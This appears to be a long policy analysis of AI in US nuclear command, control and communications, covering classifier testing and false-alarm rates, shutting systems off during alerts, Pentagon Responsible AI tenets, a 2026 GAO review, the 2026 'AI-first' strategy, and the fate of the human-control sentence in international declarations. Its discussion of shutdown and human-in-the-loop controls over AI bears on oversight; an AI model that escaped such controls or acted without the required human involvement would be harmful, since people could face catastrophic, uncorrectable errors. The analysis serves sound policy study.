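Engineers can still test parts of the task. Satellites detect missile tests, space launches and conventional missiles fired in wars, so engineers can measure how often the classifier detects a launch, identifies the missile correctly and predicts where it will land. They can replay old sensor data, including past false alarms, and add simulated missiles. They can also run the classifier beside the existing warning system for years, without letting anyone act on its output, and compare the two.

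The trouble is that the errors that matter most are very rare. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 launches and similar events a year, catches every real attack, and wrongly reports an attack once in every 10,000 events. It would raise a false alarm about once a decade. If real attacks came once a century, about ten out of every eleven alarms would be false, even though the software was right 99.99% of the time about harmless events. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

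Proving that the classifier was even this good would also take a long time. If a test produces no errors, the true error rate is below about three divided by the number of trials, with 95% confidence, by a common statistical rule. Showing a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 trials without an error, or 30 years at 1,000 events a year.

Simulation can supply the numbers much faster, but a simulated attack reflects its designers' guesses about how an enemy would behave. A real enemy might use decoys, jam sensors or attack in a pattern that nobody modelled. Thousands of successful simulations would provide little evidence of how a system would perform in such an attack.

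Comparing infrared and radar data helps a great deal in catching errors, since the two sensors are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. It helps less if one AI model processes both, because a flaw in the model could affect both readings. The reliability principle does not require separate software for each sensor, though a careful tester would probably insist on it.

Correct answers for the ranking tool are hard to define because there is no record of which option would have ended a nuclear war with the least harm. Testers can still check that the tool uses accurate flight times, leaves out options that available weapons cannot carry out, and keeps the same order when an unimportant detail changes. They can also compare its rankings with those of experienced planners in war games.

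The principle that AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" would, if taken seriously, favour narrow tools for nuclear planning and leave the weighing of aims to people. A tool that sorts options by estimated casualties or by the time they take to carry out has a narrow job that engineers can test, unlike one that recommends the "best" response. The principle would also make a general-purpose language model hard to justify, since such a model has no single defined use.

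Testing also has to continue for as long as the system is in service. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that generative models change so often that a single test before deployment is no longer enough. A new version of a model in an NC3 tool would need to be tested again, even if the supplier called the update minor.

### Switching a system off during an alert

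The "governable" principle requires a way to shut down AI that behaves in unintended ways. During a nuclear alert, the officers on duty would first have to recognize that behavior, and a false alarm can look the same as a real one for several minutes. Switching off a classifier that is correctly reporting an attack could leave the President much less time to decide, while leaving a faulty one on could lead him to launch by mistake.

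Shutting down the classifier also does not withdraw a warning it has already sent. If the report has already reached the emergency conference, someone would need to tell the participants that it was unreliable. Someone must then assess the raw sensor data in another way. The off switch is useful only if the older warning software is still running and crews still practise with it. The principle requires the ability to deactivate a system, but it does not require a backup or specify who may order the shutdown.

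The board's version mentioned "human or automated disengagement", but the adopted version does not specify either kind. This could matter because a classifier that shut itself down after detecting odd data might remove a false alarm, but an enemy could also try to trigger the shutdown.

The ranking tool is easier to stop using. STRATCOM officers could close it and brief the President from the black book, though a President who had already seen one option at the top of a list might keep favouring it. Deactivating the network-defence tool must include restoring any link it has cut, or the fault will continue after the software stops. An automatic launch system could be governable only before launch.

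### The 2021 tenets and the 2022 pathway

The principles describe what AI should be like but do not assign any work. In May 2021, the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued a memorandum that reaffirmed them and set out six "foundational tenets" for putting them into practice, under the name Responsible AI:

- governance, with oversight both across the department and inside each component
- warfighter trust, through training, testing and monitoring of systems in use
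- the product and acquisition lifecycle, with tools and guidance for managing risk as the Pentagon develops and buys AI
- requirements validation, which means building Responsible AI into the official requirements for new systems
- a Responsible AI ecosystem of allies, universities and companies
- an AI workforce with the right skills

The fourth tenet could matter a good deal for NC3. If the requirements for a new warning system included a tested fallback and a maximum false-alarm rate, the contractor would have to meet them. If the same ideas remained general principles, they might never reach the people writing the software.

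The 2022 *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* divided the tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned them to offices around the Pentagon. According to GAO, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) provides central guidance, while the components carry out the work and find their own staff and resources. One of the first tasks the components finished was naming someone to lead on Responsible AI.

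This arrangement is appealing for nuclear systems because the people who run them know them best. It also means that a component with a secret nuclear project could be largely responsible for judging its own compliance.

The tenets have limited force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that they are a memo and "not a department instruction", though she added that the department had signalled that its staff should implement them (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). A memorandum from the Deputy Secretary carries authority, but an official who neglects the tenets does not break a formal issuance.

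The ethical principles have a firmer basis where Directive 3000.09 applies, because it requires AI in the weapons it covers to comply with them. Read narrowly, the directive covers AI inside a missile but not AI that warns the President of an attack, which is bound to the principles only by a memorandum.

### What GAO found in 2026

GAO published its review of Responsible AI on October 14, 2026. A Senate committee had asked for it in a report on the 2025 defence bill. GAO surveyed ten components and had each answer questions about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's list of the ten does not include STRATCOM. It consists of the Pentagon's five armed services, two intelligence agencies (the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency), Cyber Command, Special Operations Command and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

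The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The answers were mixed:

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Governance of the project | All had taken at least one step; nine had set up oversight bodies in guidance or begun to |
| Requirements | Four said that none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
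| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven said it would happen; three did not know |

Some of these findings are less alarming than they look. Czyz pointed out that several projects were at an early stage, and a team that has identified risks may be more careful than one that has not. The answer on requirements is more worrying because the tenets are supposed to reach engineers through requirements. Three teams were also unsure about monitoring, which would be unacceptable in a missile-warning system, where a gradual change in sensor data could make a well-tested classifier unreliable.

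*Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an article in the Russian newspaper AiF, describes Pentagon AI projects including sensors on Army fighting vehicles to track drones, target recognition for uncrewed Navy vessels and AI agents to advise Marine battalions. None of the projects it describes was a nuclear command system. It does not describe the projects of the Air Force or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, both of which have nuclear duties. The closest parallel to nuclear command is a Space Force project to tell disguised weapons in orbit from debris. Like a missile-warning classifier, it has to find a rare hostile object among many harmless ones.

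Ten projects are also a small sample. CDAO officials counted 378 AI uses across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. GAO cautioned that the survey could not show how common its findings were. The survey is even weaker evidence about NC3, where nuclear safety rules might make testing stricter, or secrecy might reduce outside scrutiny.

GAO's findings about the central office are relevant to every component, because they all depend on it for guidance. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was restructuring. The office had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when it moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. By April 2026, 29 of the pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete,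 four years after the Pentagon wrote them.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that, during the gap, four components had difficulties that collaboration could have eased. The council had resumed meeting but still had no charter, so GAO thought it could stop again.

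GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter that sets out its duties and how often it meets, and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22. GAO also suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to act on GAO's earlier advice about AI responsibilities and the AI workforce.

A better-staffed office would help, but neither recommendation would give the tenets more legal force or create a standard for nuclear systems.

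### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon changed its priorities between GAO's survey and GAO's report. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force and put the department on a wartime footing. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt new frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their release. It also lets a Barrier Removal Board waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute.

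The strategy is based on the view that delay is more dangerous than imperfection. Hegseth said in a speech that month that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. The Navy later adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

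There is a reasonable case for this in much military work. If an AI tool for planning supply routes makes occasional mistakes, staff can correct them and improve the tool, while an enemy that adopted a similar tool two years earlier would have a lasting advantage. Delay can also be dangerous in network defence, because attackers who use AI will not wait for the Pentagon to finish its reviews. The argument is therefore somewhat persuasive for the third example use.

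The argument for fielding AI quickly is much weaker for nuclear warning and launch advice. The United States already has a working warning system, so waiting another year for a better classifier does relatively little harm. An error could kill millions of people, and nobody could correct it afterwards, so a rule that makes sense when mistakes are small and frequent does not carry over to these systems.

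Neither GAO nor Kane and Chaudhry mention an exemption for nuclear systems in their accounts of the strategy. The 30-day rule does not require the Pentagon to put every new model into NC3, but nothing in these accounts rules out doing so. The Barrier Removal Board's power also seems to cover tests of NC3 software that are based only on the ethical principles, since those principles are not statutory.

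The strategy does not appear to have repealed the principles. In October 2026, GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. But the strategy directed the CDAO to align existing AI policy with it, and changed what "responsible" means in practice. According to GAO, Responsible AI must now use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This requirement applies to the companies that supply AI and has little to do with whether a system is traceable, reliable or governable.

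Critics of the strategy mostly object to its speed. Kane and Chaudhry support removing old barriers but argue that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September 2026 that they were increasingly concerned that agencies were putting adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disputes that adoption and governance compete. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same thing as AI that works in operations.

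### Removing Anthropic's products

The new condition on suppliers was already the main issue in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. US forces had used Claude through Maven, a targeting platform, to help generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Anthropic insisted on restrictions covering fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Trump administration excluded the company from government systems.

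A March 2026 Pentagon memorandum on removing Anthropic's products reportedly named nuclear systems. This suggests officials thought commercial AI might have reached that part of the department, but it is not good evidence that Claude was helping to detect missiles or choose targets for nuclear strikes. Officials may have listed nuclear systems as a precaution, and even if the software was present, it could have been doing routine work such as summarising maintenance records.

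If the report is right, the memorandum was also more explicit about nuclear systems than the ethical principles have been. But its purpose was to exclude a supplier, and removing one company's model does not make its replacement safer. On May 1, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. The principles would apply equally to any of these companies' models used in NC3, and the same testing difficulties would arise.

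The department also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company challenged in court. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, Bot Mutiny reported, which suggests it was dissatisfied with a smaller panel's decision. Anthropic, a private company, had set the restrictions at issue. A limit on fully autonomous weapons would presumably have kept Claude out of an automatic launch system, which the Pentagon's own principles do not expressly forbid.

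## The Political Declaration and the nuclear sentence that was removed

With the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, the United States tried to turn the Pentagon's approach to military AI into an international norm. The State Department published a first version in February 2023 and a revised version in November, when dozens of other governments endorsed it. The February version had a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but the November version does not mention nuclear weapons.

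The deletion matters because the rules in Directive 3000.09 and the AI ethical principles do not mention nuclear weapons either. For nine months, the deleted sentence was the only part of the three general policies that directly addressed nuclear command.

### A promise by three nuclear powers

The wording goes back at least to July 2022, when France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In the paper, which does not mention AI, they promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons, and described this as long-standing policy.

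The promise was one item in a list of steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In the same list, the three governments said they had procedures to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider their options. They also offered to work with other countries on steps that the whole conference could endorse.

The words "informing and executing" extend the promise to most of the sequence from warning to launch. A satellite warning or a briefing on strike options informs the President's decision, while sending the order and turning the keys execute it.

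An automatic launch system would clearly break the promise, because no person would control the launch. The missile-warning classifier and the tool that ranks strike options both inform the decision, so the three governments could use them only if people kept control of those steps. The network-defence tool is harder to judge, but letting it act without supervision might also break the promise if it could cut a link that carries launch orders.

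The sentence does not define which actions are "critical" or how much a person must do to be involved. A government could claim that an officer who reads out the classifier's result is involved, even if the officer cannot check it. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found that states still had no shared understanding of terms such as "human control" and "human-in-the-loop".

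### The February 2023 version

The State Department included the nuclear sentence in the Declaration it released on February 16, 2023, at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The Declaration listed twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced. Most of them resembled the Pentagon's ethical principles in calling for testing, auditable methods and well-defined uses.

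In 2022, three nuclear powers had written "we will" in the nuclear sentence. The United States changed this to "States should" and kept the rest of the wording. The change turned the three powers' promise about their own weapons into advice to every country, including countries that think nobody should have nuclear weapons.

The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called the sentence "a cardinal proposal" of the Declaration. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* incorrectly reported that it would prevent any AI involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. The sentence requires people to be involved but does not rule out software that helps them.

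Few governments were ready to join the declaration. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article for the American Society of International Law, reported at the end of October that no endorsing states had been announced. Many governments were willing to sign other statements about military AI. At the same summit, 57 of them, including China, had agreed to a separate call to action. India and Israel were among the countries that did not join it, and Russia was not invited.

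The Declaration also had opponents who wanted something stronger. Many governments and campaigners were asking for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which the United States opposed. An official from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

### What changed in November

The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures instead of twelve. The State Department removed the nuclear sentence and moved the commitment to hold further talks into a separate list at the end. It also changed most of the other measures:

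| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 | Effect on nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on their use | No mention | Removes the only specific limit |
| Human judgment | Appropriate care, including "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care | Weaker |
| Senior oversight | Senior officials oversee "all" military AI with high-consequence applications | No "all", but oversight must be effective and appropriate | Slightly weaker |
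| Shutdown | Designers include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Appropriate safeguards, with deactivation as an example | Weaker but more flexible |
| Training | People who use or approve AI understand its limits | Adds reducing the risk of automation bias | Stronger |
| Documentation | Auditable methods, data and design | Also transparent to relevant defence personnel | Stronger inside the military |
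| Testing | Rigorous tests throughout a system's life, and monitoring if it keeps learning | Same tests, with monitoring as one way to protect safety features | Very small |
| Law | "Effective steps" to ensure only lawful use | "Appropriate steps", without "only"; adds using AI to protect civilians | Slightly weaker |
| Principles | States adopt, publish and implement principles | Armed forces adopt and implement the Declaration's own principles | Small |
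| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise it | "Proactive steps" to minimise it | Very small |
| Defined uses | Explicit and well defined | No change | None |
| Further talks | Talks include exports of military AI | Talks continue, with no mention of exports | Very small |

The second most important loss, after the nuclear sentence, is the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". This is the central standard of Directive 3000.09, where it applies only to weapons. The February version of the Declaration applied it to all military AI, so it would also have covered a classifier or a ranking tool.

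With both passages gone, none of the ten measures expressly requires human control. The opening paragraph still calls for armed forces to use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control", and the training measure calls for people to make informed judgments about the systems they use. These passages would support an argument against an automatic launch system, but a government could reply that the system was within the chain of command because the President had ordered officers to switch it on.

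In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), Michael Depp, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, regretted the loss of the nuclear sentence but considered the other changes either improvements or very minor. He was right about most of them, but the deletion of the reference to human judgment seems more serious. He also thought the commitment to further talks had been removed, but it remains in the closing list.

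The new wording on shutdown is less strict but may suit nuclear warning better. Under the February version, a warning classifier would have needed an off switch. The November version lets a government choose another safeguard, such as a second warning system that uses different sensors and software. That flexibility makes sense because switching off a classifier during an alert is dangerous, but a government could also decide that a much weaker safeguard is "appropriate".

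The new reference to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without thinking it through, is an improvement. The February version called for informed judgment but did not mention this bias, which is a danger for an officer who has a few minutes to assess a missile warning.

The State Department also revised the definition of AI. In the examples of what AI can do, the November version replaced February's "taking action" with "generating recommendations", which describes the ranking tool almost exactly. The change doesn't exclude an automatic launch system, because the list only gives examples and the definition still includes AI that guides physical systems.

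### What officials said about the removal

There is little public explanation for the removal. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) attributes it to American consultations with allies, which suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". The paper cites remarks by Bonnie Jenkins, then Under Secretary of State for arms control, at the Declaration's launch event on November 13, 2023.

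This is an official reason of a sort, but it leaves out which allies objected and what they objected to. They might have opposed any mention of nuclear weapons, or they might have wanted "involvement" defined before they signed.

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023), a commentary published on the day of the launch event, does not mention the deleted sentence. It goes through the final version of the Declaration paragraph by paragraph, and even explains why governments promised to "minimize" bias rather than eliminate it. Shawn Steene was a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons and had helped develop the Declaration's text.

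### Reluctance to legitimise nuclear weapons

Depp offers a more specific explanation, that many signatories were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. He does not name an official or government as his source, so this is a plausible but outside account.

The change from "we will" to "States should" helps explain the problem. A government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons can welcome a promise by nuclear powers to keep the weapons under human control. Advising other states on how to decide about using them is more awkward for that government, because it seems to accept that nuclear use can be responsible as long as a person is in charge. Ireland, Malta and San Marino, all parties to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, are on the U.S. State Department's (2023) list of endorsing states.

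However, Depp's account doesn't fully match the official one. Jenkins's explanation concerned allies, and many American allies rely on US nuclear weapons for their defence. Those allies have less reason to worry about legitimising the weapons, though some have voters who would object.

A disclaimer might also have solved the problem. The three nuclear powers had already written in their 2022 paper that they were working towards conditions for the "ultimate elimination" of nuclear weapons. A similar line in the Declaration would have made clear that endorsing human control did not mean endorsing the weapons. There is no public evidence on whether anyone proposed this.

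### The case for a wider coalition

The United States had good reasons to remove the sentence if other countries would not support the Declaration with it included. It was promoting the Declaration as a practical alternative to a treaty, and international norms that only one country supported would be a weak alternative. In January 2024, Michael Horowitz of the Pentagon was still emphasising international cooperation, and Breaking Defense (2024) reported that officials might bring dozens of countries together in the following months.

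Support for the revised version grew quickly. Steene and Jenks counted 32 endorsing states on November 1, 2023. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the number at 47 later that month, and Su and colleagues report 58 by November 2024.

These numbers do not prove that the nuclear sentence had kept governments away, because the State Department changed many other words at the same time and had nine months to persuade people. But if even a few important allies objected to the sentence, removing it was an obvious way to get agreement on the rest.

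The trade also gave up less than it might seem from the number of new supporters, because most of them had no nuclear weapons to control. Only three of the nine nuclear-armed countries are known to have endorsed the Declaration. Amber Wang of the *South China Morning Post* listed Britain and France among the countries that joined the United States in November 2023, and noted China's absence. Fox News reported in May 2024 that neither China nor Russia had endorsed it. Depp wrote two months earlier that India, Pakistan and Israel had not signed. North Korea was never a realistic candidate.

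The three nuclear-armed states that joined the Declaration had already committed to human control of their nuclear weapons in their 2022 paper. Keeping the sentence in the Declaration would not have brought any other arsenal under such a commitment, unless it had later helped persuade China or another holdout.

### A commitment that stood elsewhere

Depp thought removing the sentence would not significantly affect American policy, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review also committed the country to human control. On this view, the Declaration could focus on military AI in general and leave nuclear weapons to other documents.

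The argument is persuasive for American policy in 2023, but a new administration can change policy documents. Although a Declaration with dozens of endorsers would also have been non-binding, abandoning one of its measures would have been more embarrassing, because allies could have pointed to a promise they had made together.

Endorsing states also agreed to release appropriate information about how they carry out the Declaration's measures. If the nuclear sentence had stayed in, the United States, Britain and France would have been expected to explain how they maintain human control in nuclear command. The 2022 paper includes a general commitment to transparency about nuclear policy but no request for such an explanation.

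Some people also thought the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5) were a better group for this discussion. Depp recommended using their regular meetings on nuclear issues, since a promise from China or Russia would matter far more than one from a country without nuclear weapons. In May 2024, the State Department official Paul Dean called human control "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior" and said it would be welcome in a P5 context, according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. His remarks show where the United States wanted to take the norm next, but they don't establish that this was why it had removed the sentence six months earlier.

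Dean's remarks count against a more sinister explanation, that officials deleted the sentence because they wanted the freedom to automate nuclear decisions. Officials with that aim would hardly have spent the next year asking China and Russia to make the same promise. The most likely explanation is that some allies were uneasy about the sentence and that American officials cared more about a broad coalition than about repeating a commitment they had already made.

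### What the final measures require

The final Declaration does not mention nuclear command but still covers it. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include decision support at all levels and the software that combines intelligence and surveillance data. They also quote an American fact sheet's statement that the norms apply "regardless of a system's functionality or scope of potential effects". Unlike Directive 3000.09, the Declaration does not exclude cyberspace or unarmed platforms. It therefore covers the classifier, the ranking tool and the network-defence tool, as well as an automatic launch system that uses AI.

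The measure on senior oversight is the most useful for NC3. It applies to AI with "high-consequence applications", which clearly include software that could warn the President that a nuclear attack is under way. Steene and Jenks say that senior officials should oversee this kind of AI specifically, in addition to their general supervision of the military.

Their example of senior oversight for high-consequence AI, which the United States has endorsed, is the senior review in Directive 3000.09. This is the best-known US procedure for such oversight, but it is for autonomous weapons, so it probably doesn't cover the classifier or the ranking tool. Another procedure, perhaps a classified one, might cover them.

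Steene and Jenks point out that the measure covers development and deployment but not use. Senior officials would have to oversee the decision to install the classifier at a warning centre, but the measure would not give them any role when the classifier reported an attack.

The Declaration's testing measure could be demanding. Steene and Jenks write that testing should be more rigorous when the consequences of failure are more serious. By that standard, nuclear warning and launch software should face the strictest tests of any military AI. However, the Declaration does not set an acceptable error rate or require anyone outside the project to check the results.

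Steene and Jenks apply the same reasoning to safeguards, which should be stricter where failures would be more serious. Their example is an automatic system that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if it goes wrong, faster than a person could react. This safeguard works better without a person, but it has no equivalent for nuclear missiles already in flight.

The training measure would require officers at NORAD and STRATCOM to learn when their software is likely to be wrong and how automation bias might affect them. It refers to "personnel who use or approve the use" of AI. That could conceivably include a President who looks at a ranked list of strike options, but it is hard to imagine anyone enforcing the requirement on a President.

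The documentation measure would allow "relevant defense personnel" to see and audit how developers built these tools. Steene and Jenks state that this access does not extend to people outside a country's defence establishment. A secret NC3 project could therefore fully comply without the public or another government learning anything about it.

Endorsing states did not promise to keep a person in every launch decision, to keep AI out of any part of NC3, or to protect the time a leader has to decide. The 2022 paper included the idea of protecting this time, next to its sentence on human control, but neither version of the Declaration did. The states also created no way to check on each other, since the Declaration adds no legal obligations and leaves each government to judge what is appropriate.

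### The sentence returns in Seoul

The nuclear sentence reappeared in September 2024, at the second REAIM summit in Seoul. Su and colleagues report that the summit's Blueprint for Action repeated the wording of the 2022 paper. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 100 countries took part and that the agreement was not legally binding.

More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan. Pakistan's endorsement was a gain because, according to Depp, the country had not endorsed the Political Declaration or made any statement about human control of nuclear weapons by March of that year.

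China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint, although it had joined the call to action in The Hague. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is narrower, since it does not mention the actions that inform or execute the decision.

It is unclear why so many governments accepted in Seoul a sentence that had seemed too difficult ten months earlier. They had had more time to discuss it, which fits the reason Su and colleagues attribute to the United States for removing it. The Blueprint also came out of an international summit, so governments that endorsed it were not signing an American document about nuclear weapons. The Seoul result suggests that the objections could be overcome, and that the United States might have kept the sentence if it had been willing to wait.

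### The UN vote

The subject reached the UN General Assembly in 2025. On November 6, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved two resolutions on military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the results:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain generally | 166 | 5 | 5 |
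| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 115 | 8 | 44 |

The United States and Russia opposed both. The full General Assembly adopted the nuclear resolution on December 1 as resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so this one does not bind the United States.

The vote alone does not show why the United States opposed the nuclear resolution. Since it also opposed the general resolution, its objections probably went beyond nuclear command. It may not have wanted the General Assembly to set norms for military AI. It may also have objected to the opening of the nuclear resolution, which reaffirms that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use. The United States was not necessarily rejecting human control, which it had endorsed in Seoul under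 President Biden.

The two results also give some support to the decision to remove the nuclear sentence in 2023. The nuclear resolution received 51 fewer votes in favour than the general one on the same day and in the same committee, which shows that governments find it harder to agree about AI when nuclear weapons are involved.

But they may disagree for opposite reasons. According to Depp, the Declaration's nuclear sentence troubled governments because it seemed too accepting of nuclear weapons. The UN resolution begins with a call to eliminate nuclear weapons, which is more likely to trouble the countries that have or depend on them. A text that satisfies one group can easily lose the other's support, which makes the support for the Seoul Blueprint more impressive.

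### The A Coruña declaration

The United States moved further from these agreements at the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's declaration of 20 principles, and the United States and China both declined, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report in Dawn. The principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed.

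The low number of signatures reflected more than countries' views of those principles. The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reported that, according to delegates, strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign. A country that depends on American protection might well hesitate to sign a document that Washington had rejected.

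*Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls the agreement Pathways to Action. The agreement drew on a September 2025 report by an international commission of experts, which recommended that AI programs never be able to authorise nuclear strikes. That recommendation is narrower than the 2022 sentence because it would stop an automatic launch system but place no conditions on a warning classifier.

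The American refusal to sign is weak evidence about nuclear command. The A Coruña principles covered military AI as a whole, so the United States could reject them and still keep a person in charge of nuclear decisions. The refusal does show that the United States had become less willing to make joint promises about military AI, even vague, non-binding ones like those it spent 2023 persuading other countries to accept.

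The Political Declaration also seems to have lost momentum. After the A Coruña summit, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* described training and other support under the Declaration as "previously done". It suggested that middle powers, such as those that started the REAIM summits, take over some of this work without worrying too much about whether the United States and China take part.

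## Presidential policy on human control of nuclear decisions, 2022 to 2026

While American diplomats were deciding whether to keep the sentence on human control of nuclear decisions in the Political Declaration, U.S. nuclear policy already included a version of it. The Pentagon put it in a strategy document in October 2022, and two years later the White House made it a rule for federal agencies. President Trump withdrew the rule in June 2026, a month after his administration had repeated the underlying promise to other governments.

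### The sentence in the Nuclear Posture Review

An administration uses a nuclear posture review to explain what its nuclear weapons are for and how it will manage them. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* says that in all cases the United States will keep "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment".

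The sentence ends a paragraph on how the United States avoids starting a nuclear war by mistake. According to the paragraph, the country has safeguards against "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized launch", and it can launch its missiles during an attack but does not depend on doing so, because its forces could survive a first strike. Because the United States can wait, it has less need for a machine that decides quickly. The review also says the President would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. That is more optimistic than Blair's timeline for a massive attack, which leaves about seven minutes to decide.

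The word "misinformed" also covers a strike ordered because of a false alarm, which Directive 3000.09 does not count as an unintended engagement.

The sentence closely follows the paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted two months earlier, but it replaces "human control and involvement" with a human in the loop. Because the sentence doesn't mention AI, it covers any kind of automation, including a launch system built from fixed rules that the Pentagon might not count as AI.

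"All actions critical to" suggests that every critical step needs a person, so involving one officer at some point between detection and launch would not be enough. The review does not list the critical steps. The NORAD commander's judgement on whether an attack is real must be one of them. Another might be combining sensor reports with intelligence, much of which computers already do. The Pentagon could hand that step over completely to a classifier only if it is not critical.

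These decisions are the President's, but he does not have to be the human in the loop. At most steps, that person would be a watch officer, a commander or a member of a missile crew.

An automatic launch system is probably not exempt from the sentence just because the President would make no decision during the crisis for anyone to inform or execute. If the President had earlier ordered officers to switch the system on, a launch would execute that decision, so the sentence would require a person to be involved. Without such an order, the launch would be unauthorised.

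The sentence covers the classifier and the tool that ranks strike options only because it includes the word "informing". It allows both, but a person has to take part before their results shape the President's decision. If the sentence had mentioned only "executing", software could have produced the entire picture of the attack and recommended the response, as long as people carried out the launch.

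That person's duties are unclear. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses a 2012 definition it attributes to the Pentagon, under which a weapon with a human in the loop needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. With a human "on the loop", the operator can stop the weapon but need not approve its actions. The distinction works well for a missile crew but poorly for a warning centre, where nobody authorises targets. The review does not explain whether an officer who passes on a classifier's alert is in the loop if she could not check or withhold it.

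The word "terminate" covers decisions to stop, such as recalling bombers or calling off further strikes. By this standard, software should not be able to begin or end a nuclear operation by itself. A network-defence tool that cut the wrong link could interfere with an order to start or stop.

All this is declaratory policy, a public statement of what the government intends. Allies and adversaries learn from the sentence what to expect, but it makes no office responsible for keeping the promise.

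### The 2024 rule for agencies

President Biden's memorandum on AI, NSM-25, filled a gap in the Posture Review by calling for a separate framework, which the deputies committee of the National Security Council would publish (Arms Control Association, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). The first version came out with the memorandum in October 2024. In NSM-25, the White House (2024) expected general-purpose AI to take over many jobs that agencies had given to purpose-built tools. As AI spread, agencies would need to know where it was not allowed.

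The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibits nine uses of AI. Six are prohibited to protect individual rights, including tracking people solely because they exercise their freedom of speech and making the final decision on someone's immigration status. Two others bar agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained supervision, and from issuing intelligence based solely on AI without warning readers.

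The last of the nine items bars agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to "remove a human 'in the loop' for actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions "to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment".

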